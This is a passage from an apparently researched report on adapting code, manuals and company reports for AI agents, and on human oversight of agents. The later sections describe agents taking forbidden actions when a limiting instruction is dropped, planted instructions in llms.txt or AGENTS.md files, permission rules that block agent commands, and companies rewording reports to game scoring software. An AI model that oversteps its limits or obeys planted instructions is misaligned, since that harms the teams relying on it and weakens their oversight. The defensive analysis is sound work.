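The code that people and agents need most likely differs in the size and number of files. Ustynov estimates that an agent can read an 800-line file with one tool call and 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. Reading the same logic from 15 files would take 15 calls and more than 20,000 tokens, because each file repeats some boilerplate. He describes a typical Java web request handler that takes up eight or more files and about 170 lines, of which only about 18 contain business rules. He would merge files and remove layers that exist only to make code easier for people to understand. He also thinks duplication matters less if an agent can find and update every copy.

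Nobody has tested these proposals on code. Ustynov's only experiment used logs, and he acknowledges that looking up facts in a log is different from changing a program. He lists several objections himself. Models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long text. They were trained mostly on conventionally organised code, so an unusual layout might lead to more mistakes. Human reviewers would also have to deal with the larger files.

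The nearest evidence is from Trivedi and Schmitt's complex functions, where splitting up the code barely changed the number of tokens. That gives little reason to merge files for an agent or divide them further. Duplication is riskier because an agent can miss a copy. If the child discount appears in three places and the agent finds only two when changing it, the company will charge some families the wrong fare.

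Ustynov also suggests adding a file, CODEMAP.md, that lists a program's modules, main functions and the connections between them. This is close to the repository overviews that Gloaguen and colleagues tested, which didn't help agents find the right files any sooner. A map with exact function names might do better than a general overview, but it would need updating whenever the code changed.

### Building on an agent's code

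If agents write most of the code, keeping it clean also matters because the next agent has to work with it. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested whether agent-written code makes later work harder. They took tasks from four existing benchmarks and removed the bodies of certain functions from the code. An agent rewrote those functions from a description, and the researchers kept only versions that passed the tests for existing behaviour without already solving the benchmark task. An agent then attempted each task twice, once on the agent-written version and once on the original human code.

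The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, they solved fewer tasks when building on agent-written code than on human-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, where it solved 45.2% of tasks with human-written code and 32.0% with agent-written code. Agents did better on agent-written code in three combinations, and one showed no difference. Agents tried each task only once with each version of the code, so individual results are uncertain, but the overall direction is fairly clear. In the 454 cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one using human-written code 64.3% of the time.

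Standard measures of maintainability didn't explain the gap. No difference between the two starting versions in length, number of possible paths, depth of nesting or variety of symbols predicted which attempt would succeed. Whether the agent had changed how the code checked its input or handled errors was a better predictor. When it had, the odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high.

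Suppose the ferry company's original `fareFor` function stops with an error if it gets an unknown passenger type, while an agent's rewrite returns the adult fare. Both versions pass the existing tests. Later, another agent adds bicycles but misses one of the places that need updating. The original function would stop with an error that shows what is missing, but the rewrite would charge the adult fare for a bicycle and nobody would notice.

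Changes like this account for only part of the gap. All the factors that Patel and colleagues examined explained little of the overall pattern, and a model used as a judge linked the failing test to such a change in only about a fifth of the cases it reviewed. The comparison may also favour human code, because the hidden tests come from the original projects. Their developers may have written tests that expect a particular error or default value that the agent's version changed.

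These results weaken the claim that the same qualities serve people and agents, at least for qualities that a code checker can count. An agent's function can score as well as a person's and still cause trouble later. But predictable error handling helps people too, and a function that silently returns the adult fare could easily mislead a programmer. Patel and colleagues didn't test human programmers, so their experiment can't show that people and agents need different things. It does show that teams should review how agent-written code handles unexpected input, even when the code looks tidy.

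Patel and colleagues' results fit with those of Borg and colleagues if the size of the difference between the compared code matters. Borg and colleagues deliberately compared files with high and low scores, whereas Patel and colleagues compared two versions of the same functions, which may have been too similar for the measures to show a difference.

Asking an agent to tidy up doesn't reliably improve the scores either. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (Horikawa et al., 2026) examined 403 changes to Python code that coding agents had described as improving readability or clarity. A standard maintainability index fell in 56.1% of them, and only 9.7% simplified the paths through the code. However, the median fall was tiny, and the index penalises longer code even when the extra lines make it clearer. Given what Patel and colleagues found, a slightly lower score is weak evidence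 that the next agent will struggle.

Other properties of a repository may matter more. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) compared how long pull requests took to reach a decision. The variation between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's in the same repositories, and the properties the researchers measured didn't explain it. Reviewers' habits affect waiting times as much as the code does, so the cause could be a policy on AI contributions rather than layout.

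### Do teams choose a language for the agent?

A person works best in a language the team knows, with tools that catch mistakes early. An agent also benefits from such tools, but its familiarity with a language comes from training data. Ronacher and Lopopolo both consider that familiarity when they choose technology. Beyond such personal accounts, there is little evidence that projects pick a language because agents handle it well.

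The best-documented recent change of language had a different motive, which was to prevent memory errors. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript applications, and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he explains why he moved about 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust. Bun had recurring crashes and leaks because its code freed memory too early, twice or not at all. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, and the language frees memory automatically. Sumner considered a strict style guide for Zig but concluded that "Compiler errors are a better feedback loop than a style guide."

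AI made the change affordable. Using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, Sumner completed in 11 days what he estimates would have taken three engineers a year. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. He doesn't say that models write better Rust than Zig, but compiler errors did suit agents, because he could divide about 16,000 of them among 64 copies of Claude. Compiler errors are an enforced check, and they help programmers for the same reason.

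Sumner also had Claude keep the new code close to the old for the sake of human readers, so that anyone who understood the Zig version could follow the Rust one. The drawback was that most of the 19 known faults the rewrite introduced came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, Rust removed a line from the released program because the line was inside a check that runs only during development.

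*How Codex is built* (The Pixel Pioneers, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose Rust for the Codex command-line tool even though its model was weaker in Rust, and that the team expected the model to catch up. *The codex-rs Architecture* (Vaughan, 2026) adds practical reasons, such as easier installation and lower memory use. In both projects, the needs of the program came first.

Switching languages is also getting easier. Willison quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who took the Bun rewrite as a sign that a project could now move to almost any language in a week or two. That is optimistic for most teams. Bun had a test suite with about a million checks, and because the suite was written in TypeScript, it could test the old and new versions equally well. Still, if switching later takes less work, a team has less reason to choose a language to suit today's models.

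### What models choose when nobody tells them

Models can also influence technology without anyone planning it. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, benchmark tasks that did not specify a language. The models used Python for 90 to 97% of these tasks. The study then asked them to write the initial code for five projects, such as a fast trading platform, whose performance or other requirements make Python a poor fit. Python was still the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust.

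When asked which programming language would be best for each project, the models ranked the one they actually used first in only 7 of 40 cases. They also tended to use older libraries. Pandas, a data library from 2010, appeared in 58% of the benchmark tasks, while its newer competitor Polars never appeared.

These models are now old, and a default doesn't show what a model can do. Claude Fable 5 wrote most of Bun's Rust code because Sumner asked for Rust. Existing code seems to limit the effect too, probably because an agent working in an established repository follows the choices it finds there. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests by coding agents added a new library to the project. The agents also used a wider range of libraries than models had in the earlier experiments.

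An agent has more freedom in a new project. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests that named no tools. The agent's most common choice overall was to write its own code, which it did in 12 of 20 categories. When asked for a way to switch features on and off, for example, it built one instead of recommending an existing service. Amplifying, which published the study, now sells help to companies that want agents to find and use their products, so it has an interest in showing that these choices matter.

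Custom code may suit an agent, which can read all of it in the repository, but it gives people more code to maintain and has no outside community to find its faults. A team starting a project should therefore choose the language and main libraries itself, and record those choices before the agent writes the first file.

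## Manuals, websites and company reports written for machine readers

A team that prepares its code for an agent usually benefits from the result itself, but a manual or an annual report goes to outsiders, whose interests may differ from the company's. Customers open a manual to find an answer, while the company may also hope they notice its paid products. Managers may prefer a flattering annual report to the accurate one investors want. The findings on code are therefore most likely to apply to technical documentation, where both sides usually want the reader to get the software working.

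### An index for agents

In */llms.txt* (2024), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the company Answer.AI, proposed that websites publish a short index for language models. A normal web page surrounds its text with menus, advertisements and scripts, which cost an agent tokens and are hard to strip out cleanly. The index, llms.txt, lists the most useful pages and links to plain copies of them in Markdown, a format that marks headings and links with ordinary characters. The ferry company could publish this one for developers who sell its tickets:

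```
# Ferry Ticket API

> Look up sailings and sell tickets.

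## Guides

- [Fares](/docs/fares.md): passenger types and discounts
- [Refunds](/docs/refunds.md): deadlines and fees
```

Only the first line of the llms.txt index is compulsory. An agent working on refunds can read the index, fetch the refunds page and ignore the rest. Each page's plain copy has the same address as the original, with `.md` either added at the end or in place of the old extension. In August 2026, Howard revised the proposal in *The /llms.txt file, v2*. A page can now carry labelled links to its plain copy and to the index that covers it, so agents no longer have to guess where these are.

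Plain copies also help agents that cannot run a page's scripts. Borysenko (2026), in *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, recorded how nine coding agents fetched a documentation page. Only Aider and OpenCode used a full browser. Lighter programs, such as the one in Claude Code, receive only what the server sends, so they could get almost no text from a manual that assembles its pages in the reader's browser.

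### Do assistants use the index?

Most llms.txt files receive no requests. Linehan (2026), in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, examined the traffic of 137,210 domains that use analytics software from Ahrefs, a search-marketing company. About 28% of the domains had an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. The other 1,100 or so received about 22,000 requests in total. Named AI tools made 19.5% of these requests, and the services that fetch pages for AI search made only 1.1%. Tools that check or study llms.txt files made 12%.

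The breakdown depends on identifying the visitors, though the 97% figure does not. In Borysenko's tests, Claude Code, Cline and Junie identified themselves only by the general-purpose download programs they used. Linehan attributed 14.9% of requests to unidentified visitors, some of which may have been agents. But Linehan also points out that a tool may fetch a file and never use its contents.

Howard expects agents to use the index for software manuals, which most of these domains probably don't publish. Borysenko did test a documentation site, with nine coding agents and six assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity. None requested its llms.txt in any of three attempts. However, Borysenko had given each tool the address of the main documentation page and asked it to fetch the documentation from there, so it had little need to look for an index.

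A test by Mintlify, which hosts documentation, gave agents more reason to look. Shah describes how Claude Code with Sonnet 5 and Codex with GPT-5.5 answered five questions about each of 20 documentation sites. They tried each question three times with each of four versions of the site. Jamdesk's *What Is llms.txt, and Does It Work for Your Docs?* (2026) recalculated from Mintlify's data how often an agent requested a page that didn't exist. These are the averages per question for three of the versions:

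| Version of the documentation | Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | Codex, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 1.12 | 3.33 |
| Markdown pages | 0.79 | 2.05 |
| Markdown pages with a link to llms.txt | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The fall in the last row is large, but part of it comes from how failures were counted. An agent's request for llms.txt on a site without one counted as a failure, so adding the file automatically removed those failures. The counts also measure wasted requests rather than correct answers. Mintlify and Jamdesk both sell software that generates llms.txt files, though Jamdesk itself advises spending little time on them.

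The test also conflicts with Linehan's conclusion that AI tools never look for llms.txt files, which she inferred from finding no requests from them for files that didn't exist. At least some coding agents apparently do look for one when they search a manual. Howard writes in *Changes* (2026) that coding agents use these files "reliably". Mintlify's results make that plausible for manuals that link to the index, but not for websites in general.

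The case for using llms.txt to appear in AI search results is much weaker. Jamdesk cites a study of about 300,000 domains by SE Ranking, another search-marketing company, which found no correlation between having the file and being cited in AI answers. Google says its search engine doesn't use such files, including for its AI answers. Yet when openEHR, which publishes standards for health records, introduced its own index, it told its community that most major engines already honoured the convention.

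Google's position looks inconsistent because Lighthouse, its Chrome team's tool for testing websites, checks for an llms.txt file. According to Linehan, Google's John Mueller called the file a "temporary crutch" that may save coding tools some tokens, and said it is not for search. Google also publishes an llms.txt file for developers who use its Gemini models.

### When an agent needs the manual

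An index only helps if the agent needs the pages it lists. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found that documentation stopped helping once an agent could read the source code, in five settings with two families of models, one of them Qwen 3.6. In one comparison, the agent solved one task only with a short description and five only without it. Longer descriptions did more harm, because they encouraged the agent to rewrite a file that needed only a small repair.

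This is similar to the result for repository overviews, which mostly repeated what agents could find themselves. It suggests that a company should focus on manuals for things whose code an agent can't see, such as a payment service or the ferry company's ticket API.

Agents rarely open a reference manual inside a repository. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 real sessions, 380 of them with Claude Code. When agents looked something up in the project's documents, they chose instruction files or agents' working notes 57.4% of the time and API references only 2.3%. After a failed test, build or tool call, their first response was to read documentation in only 5.4% of cases.

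These figures leave out websites and anything the harness loads automatically, so they don't measure how often agents consult online manuals. A language model did much of the sorting into document types, and no person checked its work. Still, troubleshooting documents accounted for 11 of the 3,033 occasions on which an agent read or wrote documentation, which gives little support to the common advice to write troubleshooting guides for agents, at least inside the repository.

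A second copy of a manual can diverge from the first. Agent Score, an automatic checker, compared ten pages of Claude Code's manual with their Markdown copies. Three differed in substance, with an average of 13% missing. If a warning about deleting files appears in only one version, a developer and an agent will work from different instructions, and the developer may not find out until files have been deleted. The maintainers of Open MPI, a library for running programs across many computers, designed their machine-readable files so that nobody would have to maintain a second reference by hand.

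The llms.txt file is also a security risk because few people open it, so an attacker who gained access could add a harmful instruction or link that stayed there for months. Linehan recommends treating the file like code by recording changes and limiting who may edit it.

### Controlled English

Companies were adapting manuals to software long before language models. In the 1990s Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, introduced Caterpillar Technical English so that translation software could handle its service manuals. Writers had to use approved words and avoid sentences that the software could interpret in two ways. "Check the pump with the gauge", for example, could mean that the gauge is a tool or part of the pump. A program enforced the rules by checking the text and sending problem sentences back to the writer.

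The writers had more work, and the translation department benefited, as did customers through it. People who read the English version might also have benefited, since a mechanic can misread the sentence about the gauge too. The closest evidence comes from Simplified English, a similar set of rules the aircraft industry developed for human readers. Shubert, Spyridakis and colleagues tested it on two aircraft maintenance procedures in 1995. Readers understood the more complex procedure better in Simplified English and found information in it more easily.

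That experiment didn't use text written for translation software, so it can't show whether Caterpillar's customers benefited. But it suggests that such strict rules needn't make a manual worse for people, especially when the subject is difficult. Modern language models can process much looser prose than the software of the 1990s could, so companies have less need to write this way for software, though they might still do it to help their mechanics.

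### Who pays for the manual

Tailwind CSS is a free framework for styling websites. Its maker, Tailwind Labs, earned money from ready-made components and sponsorships, which developers discovered through the documentation. On 18 November 2025, a developer proposed adding an llms.txt file to that documentation. Co-founder Adam Wathan rejected the proposal in January 2026, the day after laying off three of the company's four engineers.

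*Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models* (Gooding, 2026) quotes Wathan as writing, "Making it easier for LLMs to read our docs just means less traffic." In a longer comment, reproduced by Weichart (2026), he agreed that the feature would be useful and said he wanted to find a way to add it. But visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, revenue was down by nearly 80%, and "the docs are the only way people find out about our commercial products".

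Others in the discussion argued that making Tailwind easier to use would eventually help the business. Wathan replied that the framework was already growing faster than ever while its revenue collapsed. Another critic pointed out that the company gave paying sponsors an AGENTS.md file. Wathan said this was a short list of his own opinions on how to write Tailwind code, not a substitute for the documentation.

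Wathan's figures are strong evidence that popularity no longer paid for the work, but weaker evidence that lost visits were the main cause. If visits and revenue fell over the same period, the company was earning only about a third as much per visit as before, so something else must have reduced revenue too. An AI assistant can write many of the components that Tailwind Labs sold. Gooding also notes that customers paid once for lifetime access, so the company depended on finding new ones.

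Refusing the file probably protected very little because, as Gooding observes, language models could already read the documentation on the open web. Wathan's real objection was to the general shift of readers to assistants, which he couldn't stop by leaving out an index.

Later events support his view that the company needed a different source of income. PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs* reports that Vercel, Google AI Studio and others promised sponsorship within two days of the news. The company also began offering skills for coding agents through ui.sh. Later in 2026 it joined Shopify, whose products rely on the framework, and closed its paid products to new customers. In *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*, Wathan writes that the team will no longer try to build a business around Tailwind.

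The makers of Nuxt, another web framework, made the opposite choice after Vercel bought their company. They published llms.txt files and gave away a product they had previously sold. Vercel doesn't need people to visit Nuxt's manual to earn money from them, so it can welcome readers who send an agent instead. A project that depends on income from visits to its website has to replace that income before it can do the same.

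Some developers hope that adapting their project's documentation will make models choose it more often. *Improving LLM discoverability by introducing llms.txt, sitemap, MD routes, content negotiation*, a proposal to the developers of the web framework Ruby on Rails, cites a benchmark in which 13 models never chose Ruby in 1,267 solutions. The proposal treats this as a discoverability problem, which seems doubtful because a model that picks Python by default has no reason to open Ruby's index first. Better documentation might help an agent that is already using Rails, but that is a different goal from getting models to choose it.

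### Company reports and the software that scores them

Investors were using software to read company reports long before programmers were using coding agents. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies how this practice changed the annual and quarterly reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The commission's servers recorded every download. Cao and colleagues classed a visitor as a machine if one internet address fetched the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. Machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The researchers used past downloads to estimate how many machine readers each company could expect. Their second measure was the share of each company owned by investors that used AI.

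Companies that expected more machine readers filed reports that were easier for software to process. For example, programs could more reliably separate tables and numbers from the surrounding text, and the reports contained fewer unusual characters. People lose nothing from this, and some benefit indirectly when an analyst's program copies the right figure.

The same companies also changed their wording. Many investors' programs judged a report's tone by counting negative words. General-purpose word lists worked poorly for financial text because they classed ordinary business terms such as "tax" and "liability" as negative. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list designed for finance. Companies with many machine readers then cut back on the negative words in this list, relative to negative words found only in an older, general list. Companies with few machine readers did so less.

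The timing makes this persuasive. Companies might choose cheerful words for many reasons, but a new word list for software shouldn't change how an ordinary shareholder reacts to a word. The study is still observational, and a download doesn't show what a program did with the report.

Suppose the ferry company writes, "The winter route made a loss because of storms," and a manager changes this to "Storms held the winter route's result below zero." The facts are the same, but a program that counts negative words will give the new sentence a better score because it no longer contains "loss". The new sentence is also slightly harder for a person to understand. By contrast, moving the route's results from a picture into a proper table lets a program read the numbers without making them look any better.

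A company can test for this difference by having people or models answer the same factual questions from the old and new versions. If the answers improve, the text has become easier to read, but if only the score improves, the company has adapted to the measurement. This problem also affects tests of coding agents.

Language models should be harder to influence by swapping single words, because they take the rest of the sentence into account. But companies may adapt to them too. The published version of the study uses the 2018 release of BERT, an early language model, as a second event, and Cao and colleagues report that it also supports the link between machine readers and less negative wording. BERT is far less capable than current models, so this doesn't show that a company can get Claude or GPT-6.2 to rate its results more favorably by changing its wording.

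Newer models may even extract more from a report than its writers intended. *Corporate Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Cao and Chen, 2025) describes how AI tools can infer a company's strategy from its job advertisements and conference calls with investors. If so, a company gains less from softening the language in one document, because a model can compare it with all the others.

Advisers already offer help with writing for machine readers. Everything-PR's *The New Rules of AI-Readable Disclosures* (2026) recommends consistent names, specific descriptions of risk and numbers tied to clear claims, all of which a human investor would also want.

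### What Google asks writers to change

In May 2026, Google (2026) announced guidance for website owners who want to appear in its AI search results. Very little of it is specific to AI. Google says owners don't need to split pages into small pieces or add special files. They also don't need to rephrase their text for a model, since Google's systems recognise synonyms. Google advises them to write for people, organise pages with headings and paragraphs, and offer something that isn't available elsewhere, such as first-hand experience.

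The guidance also warns against making a separate page for every way someone might phrase a question. Google treats this as spam if the main purpose is to influence rankings or AI answers. Here the same distinction as in the company reports carries a penalty. Google has its own reasons for drawing it, because pages written for the ranking system make its search results worse. Google offers no experiments to support its style advice, although it knows what its own search engine uses.

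The advice covers Google Search, not coding agents, which may fetch a manual directly, with every token they read adding to the cost. An llms.txt file is worth adding to the ferry company's ticket API manual if the manual's publishing software can generate the file and link to it from every page. The page that advertises day trips doesn't need one. Both the manual and that page should state the refund deadline in plain text.

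## Can people still understand and check the work?

The ferry company's staff are still responsible for the fares it charges, however well it prepares its code and manuals for an agent. They need oversight, which is the ability to understand, check and correct what an assistant does. Developers need to understand the code well enough to notice mistakes. Someone has to review each change or decide which changes can go in without review. Someone also has to control the rules the agent follows.

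Adaptation could help or harm each of these tasks. Short files and plain names should make the fare calculation easier for a person to follow, but if the agent makes every fare change, people get less practice at following it. Reviewers can use written conventions to decide what to check, but the same conventions may help the agent produce changes faster than anyone can read them. An instruction file lets the whole team see the rules, though people may then trust a rule that nothing enforces.

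### Students who built a game with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand code after an agent has written it. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of tic-tac-toe with a 5-by-5 board and two moves per turn. They randomly assigned each student one of two assistants, both running GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the files and gave only short, general examples, so students had to write the code themselves or adapt the examples.

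The students had 50 minutes, and nobody told them a test would follow. Each then answered twelve questions about their own code without being able to open it, though some questions included a short excerpt. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions to fit each student's files, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
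| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Averaged over the four types, the agent group scored about 67% and the chatbot group about 84%. The largest gap is in the second row, where students who had used the agent recognised their own code little more often than the 50% expected from guessing. This is less of a problem for oversight, because a reviewer normally has the file open and doesn't need to remember its wording. The gap in the third row is more worrying, because these students often didn't know the code's purpose even while looking at it.

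The last row shows almost no difference. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that students who use an agent still learn how their website behaves but not how its code works.

The agent group had finished more of the game, and in less time. In a second task, everyone used the chatbot to add three features to their own game, such as a reset button, and the two groups did about equally well. The agent users started with a better program but understood it less. In the researchers' statistical model, the better start raised performance on the second task by about 18 percentage points, and the weaker understanding lowered it by about 20. The model assumes understanding caused the later success, which the experiment couldn't test directly. Still, good code seems to make up for some lack of understanding, at least for an hour or two.

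Scores also varied with how the students reviewed the agent's work. The seven who at some point accepted its changes one file at a time averaged 77.7% on the questions. The six who at some point accepted changes simply by sending the next request averaged 61.5%. A student could be in both groups. The file-by-file reviewers had also scored higher on an earlier web development quiz, 71.4% to 60.3%, so part of their advantage probably came from experience. An analysis that adjusted for quiz scores also favored file-by-file review, but the groups were so small that this result is only suggestive. Even the file-by-file reviewers averaged lower than the students who had used the chatbot.

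Within the agent group, students whose JavaScript files had fewer lines understood them better. This finding is the most relevant to adapting a codebase, since a team can ask its agent for shorter code or use a linter to limit file length. But it doesn't show that shortening the code would help, because students who understood the problem may have asked for small, precise changes and so received shorter programs.

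A smaller share of comments was also associated with better understanding, which seems to conflict with the advice that Claude gave Thomas. One student's feedback suggests a possible explanation, which is that comments may help people find their way around a program without teaching them how it works. The comments showed this student where to add new features, but the code as a whole was still hard to understand because the student hadn't fully reviewed it.

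The students in the agent group knew they understood less, and they still preferred the agent. A team therefore can't rely on its developers to choose the slower method so that they understand the code better. GPT-4.1 is far behind the models in use in December 2026. A stronger agent would need less correction, so its users would probably have even less reason to read the code.

### Skills that people are still learning

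Shen and Tamkin ran a related experiment at Anthropic in 2026 on people learning an unfamiliar programming library. Balepur and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI tools built to complete tasks harm the learning of new skills. They note that Shen and Tamkin studied skills people could use again elsewhere, while their own study asked whether students understood the program they had just submitted.

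*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that an experienced professional can still be a beginner with a particular library. It argues that people learn partly through the effort a task requires, so they learn less when an assistant takes over that effort.

If that is right, people will lose more understanding from some adaptations than from others. A developer at a ferry company who has written TypeScript for ten years loses little when an agent adds another fare rule in TypeScript. But if the company moves to Rust because its agent works well in Rust, the same developer becomes a beginner, and the agent does the work that would have taught them the language.

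Both experiments tested the use of assistants, and neither compared an adapted repository with an ordinary one. Their results apply to adaptation only where it changes how much code people write or read. Naming the package manager in AGENTS.md hardly changes that, but OpenAI's agent-first arrangement changes it a great deal, because nobody writes code by hand and human review is optional. To measure the effect of adaptation itself, researchers could have two groups use the same agent, one in an adapted repository and the other in an ordinary version of it, then ask both groups the kind of questions that Balepur and colleagues used.

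### What human and agent reviewers notice

People who don't write the code can still catch mistakes in review, and many projects now have agents reviewing as well. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compares human and agent reviewers in 300 open-source projects. It covers 278,790 conversations from 2022 to November 2025, each attached to particular lines of a proposed change. The agents included CodeRabbit, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. GitHub doesn't record which version of an agent wrote a comment, so the results can't be linked to particular models.

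| | Human reviewers | Agent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations started | 123,393 | 155,397 |
| Specific code suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share of suggestions adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Suggestions adopted (approximate) | 14,500 | 14,600 |

The last row shows that agents and people contributed about the same number of adopted suggestions, but developers had to read more suggestions from agents to find them. Developers adopted about one in six suggestions from agents and more than half of those from people.

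The 16.6% also understates how often the agents had found a real problem. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 rejected suggestions that had received a reply. In 28.7% of cases the suggested code was wrong, but in another 24.0% the developer fixed the problem differently.

Agents and people also commented on different things. More than 95% of the agents' comments reported a defect or proposed an improvement to the code. When people reviewed code written by other people, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it. One reviewer asked, "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" A question like this can reveal that the change shouldn't be made, which a reviewer looking only for defects may miss. That share was 17% when people reviewed code written by agents, perhaps because they expected less useful answers or because the changes were simpler.

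Adaptation might help agents share knowledge of the project when they review code. Developers adopted 75.8% of human reviewers' suggestions that passed on this kind of knowledge, such as the new name of a class. That was the highest adoption rate for any type of comment, but agents rarely made such suggestions. If the team wrote this knowledge down, a reviewing agent could apply it. Zhong and colleagues recommend trying this but haven't tested it.

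Zhong and colleagues found that review conversations were 11.8% longer when people reviewed an agent's code than when they reviewed a person's. Conversations about human-written code averaged only 1.76 comments, so the increase amounts to about one extra comment in every five conversations. In one conversation about an agent's code, the agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then explained that it couldn't create one. The number of comments is a poor measure of how long people spend reading. The study also identified reviewers by their accounts, so a comment that someone copied from a chatbot counts as human.

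### Changes that nobody reads

The amount of new code makes it harder to keep people involved. Smith (2026), in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*, reports that GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026 and that agents have driven a fivefold increase. The analyst Mitch Ashley calls the resulting problem "verification debt". But an agent may commit its work many times during one task, so the number of commits doesn't measure how long people spend on review or how many changes they merge unread.

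According to zmninjang's *Agent development model*, the developers of this camera app merge agents' changes without line-by-line human review and use other checks instead. They have reverted 14 of 2,313 commits and recorded each reversal for later agents. No single machine can test all five platforms the app runs on, so the developers write down how the platforms differ and run automatic tests. They also score the app's built-in assistant before and after every change to its prompts.

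Such measures can catch problems that a person reading the code on one computer would miss. But a test finds only the kinds of fault its author anticipated, and it can't show whether the change should be made at all.

A team can choose which changes people read. The ferry company could require a person to approve any change to fares or refunds, and let tests and a reviewing agent check a change to the colour of a button.

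### Why a written prohibition is weaker than a check

The rules matter more when people let some changes through unread. For example, AGENTS.md might contain the line "Never run `npm publish`", meant to keep the agent from releasing the company's code to the public. Like any line in the file, it doesn't block the command if the model requests it anyway. With a permission rule, the harness compares each requested command with a list and refuses any that match.

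Developers often rely on the weaker kind. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, searched 481 public CLAUDE.md files for security rules and checked whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce each one. These are some of the rules:

| Written rule | Can a built-in control enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Do not run `rails credentials` | Yes, by blocking the command |
| Commit and push only when asked | Yes, by asking for approval before the command runs |
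| Run `npm publish` only for a release | No, because the control can't tell whether a release is due |
| Never commit secrets or tokens | No, because the controls don't read what is in a commit |

Only about 4 to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule. A language model that judged all 870 rules found a matching control for 16.6% of them. Two security practitioners labelled a sample and settled their disagreements under a stricter standard, which gave an estimate of 4.4%. Yan's keyword search missed about a third of the security rules in the files. Many of the projects were small, so the figures may not apply to large, established ones.

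A rule without a built-in control may still be enforced, because a team can add its own control, such as a program that scans every commit for passwords. Yan didn't count such additions or test whether agents obeyed the rules. The study does show how little feedback the file gives its writer. A programmer who makes a mistake in code may get an error message, but an unenforced rule looks the same as an enforced one. Forceful wording doesn't distinguish them either. By the model's count, 23% of rules with "never" had a matching control, compared with 7% of those with "must".

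Written rules can still have a large effect. Yan cites research, without naming the agent involved, in which removing one sentence about the limits of a task raised the share of forbidden actions from 0 to 17.1%. But McMillan's agent left out a required comment in more than a third of its functions. A written rule is enough for comments, because a missing one does little harm, but a single published password can do serious harm, so passwords need a check.

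Checks can also interrupt an agent's work. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a research project that used permission rules to keep an agent away from part of its code. The harness refused 64 requests in seven weeks. In 54 of these, the agent had chained several commands in one line and only one broke a rule, but the harness blocked the whole line. No refusal blocked ordinary work on the protected files, so the burden was about nine interruptions a week. A project that edits its protected files every day might have many more.

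Pike (2026), in *Guidelines and Guardrails Belong in Git*, recommends turning written guidelines into automatic checks where practical. For example, a team can have a script reject enormous files instead of asking the agent not to create them. He also warns that current models cause trouble by following bad rules too closely. If an instruction file requires every fix to begin with a failing test, agents will eventually write thousands of useless tests, including some that only check that a button's wording hasn't changed. Enforcing that rule automatically would make things worse, so a team should make sure a rule is sensible before automating it.

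### Who controls the rules

Anyone who can edit an instruction file can steer every agent that reads it. A developer might add "Skip the slow payment tests" to save time on one task and forget to remove it, or an attacker might add it on purpose. The line would affect every later task, but because it is one short sentence in a text file, it may attract less attention than a suspicious change to the payment code.

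Pike reports that several teams he has helped required people to review changes to code but not to the instruction file AGENTS.md. Agents also often help write their own instructions. In his census, Zarzycki found a coding agent's signature on 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that had changed instruction files, though the signature doesn't show which words the agent wrote or whether a person approved them.

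The ferry company should therefore make someone responsible for AGENTS.md and require that person's approval for changes to it. It should do the same for linters, tests and permission settings, because a check offers little protection if the agent can edit it without anyone noticing.

### Rules without reasons

Anyone deciding whether to approve or delete a rule needs to know why it exists. In Zarzycki's census, about three-quarters (74.0%) of directives, meaning statements that require, forbid or permit something, gave no reason. Most files explained at least one directive, but only 10.8% of repositories mentioned an incident or other evidence behind any of them. These figures are approximate because a model assigned the labels.

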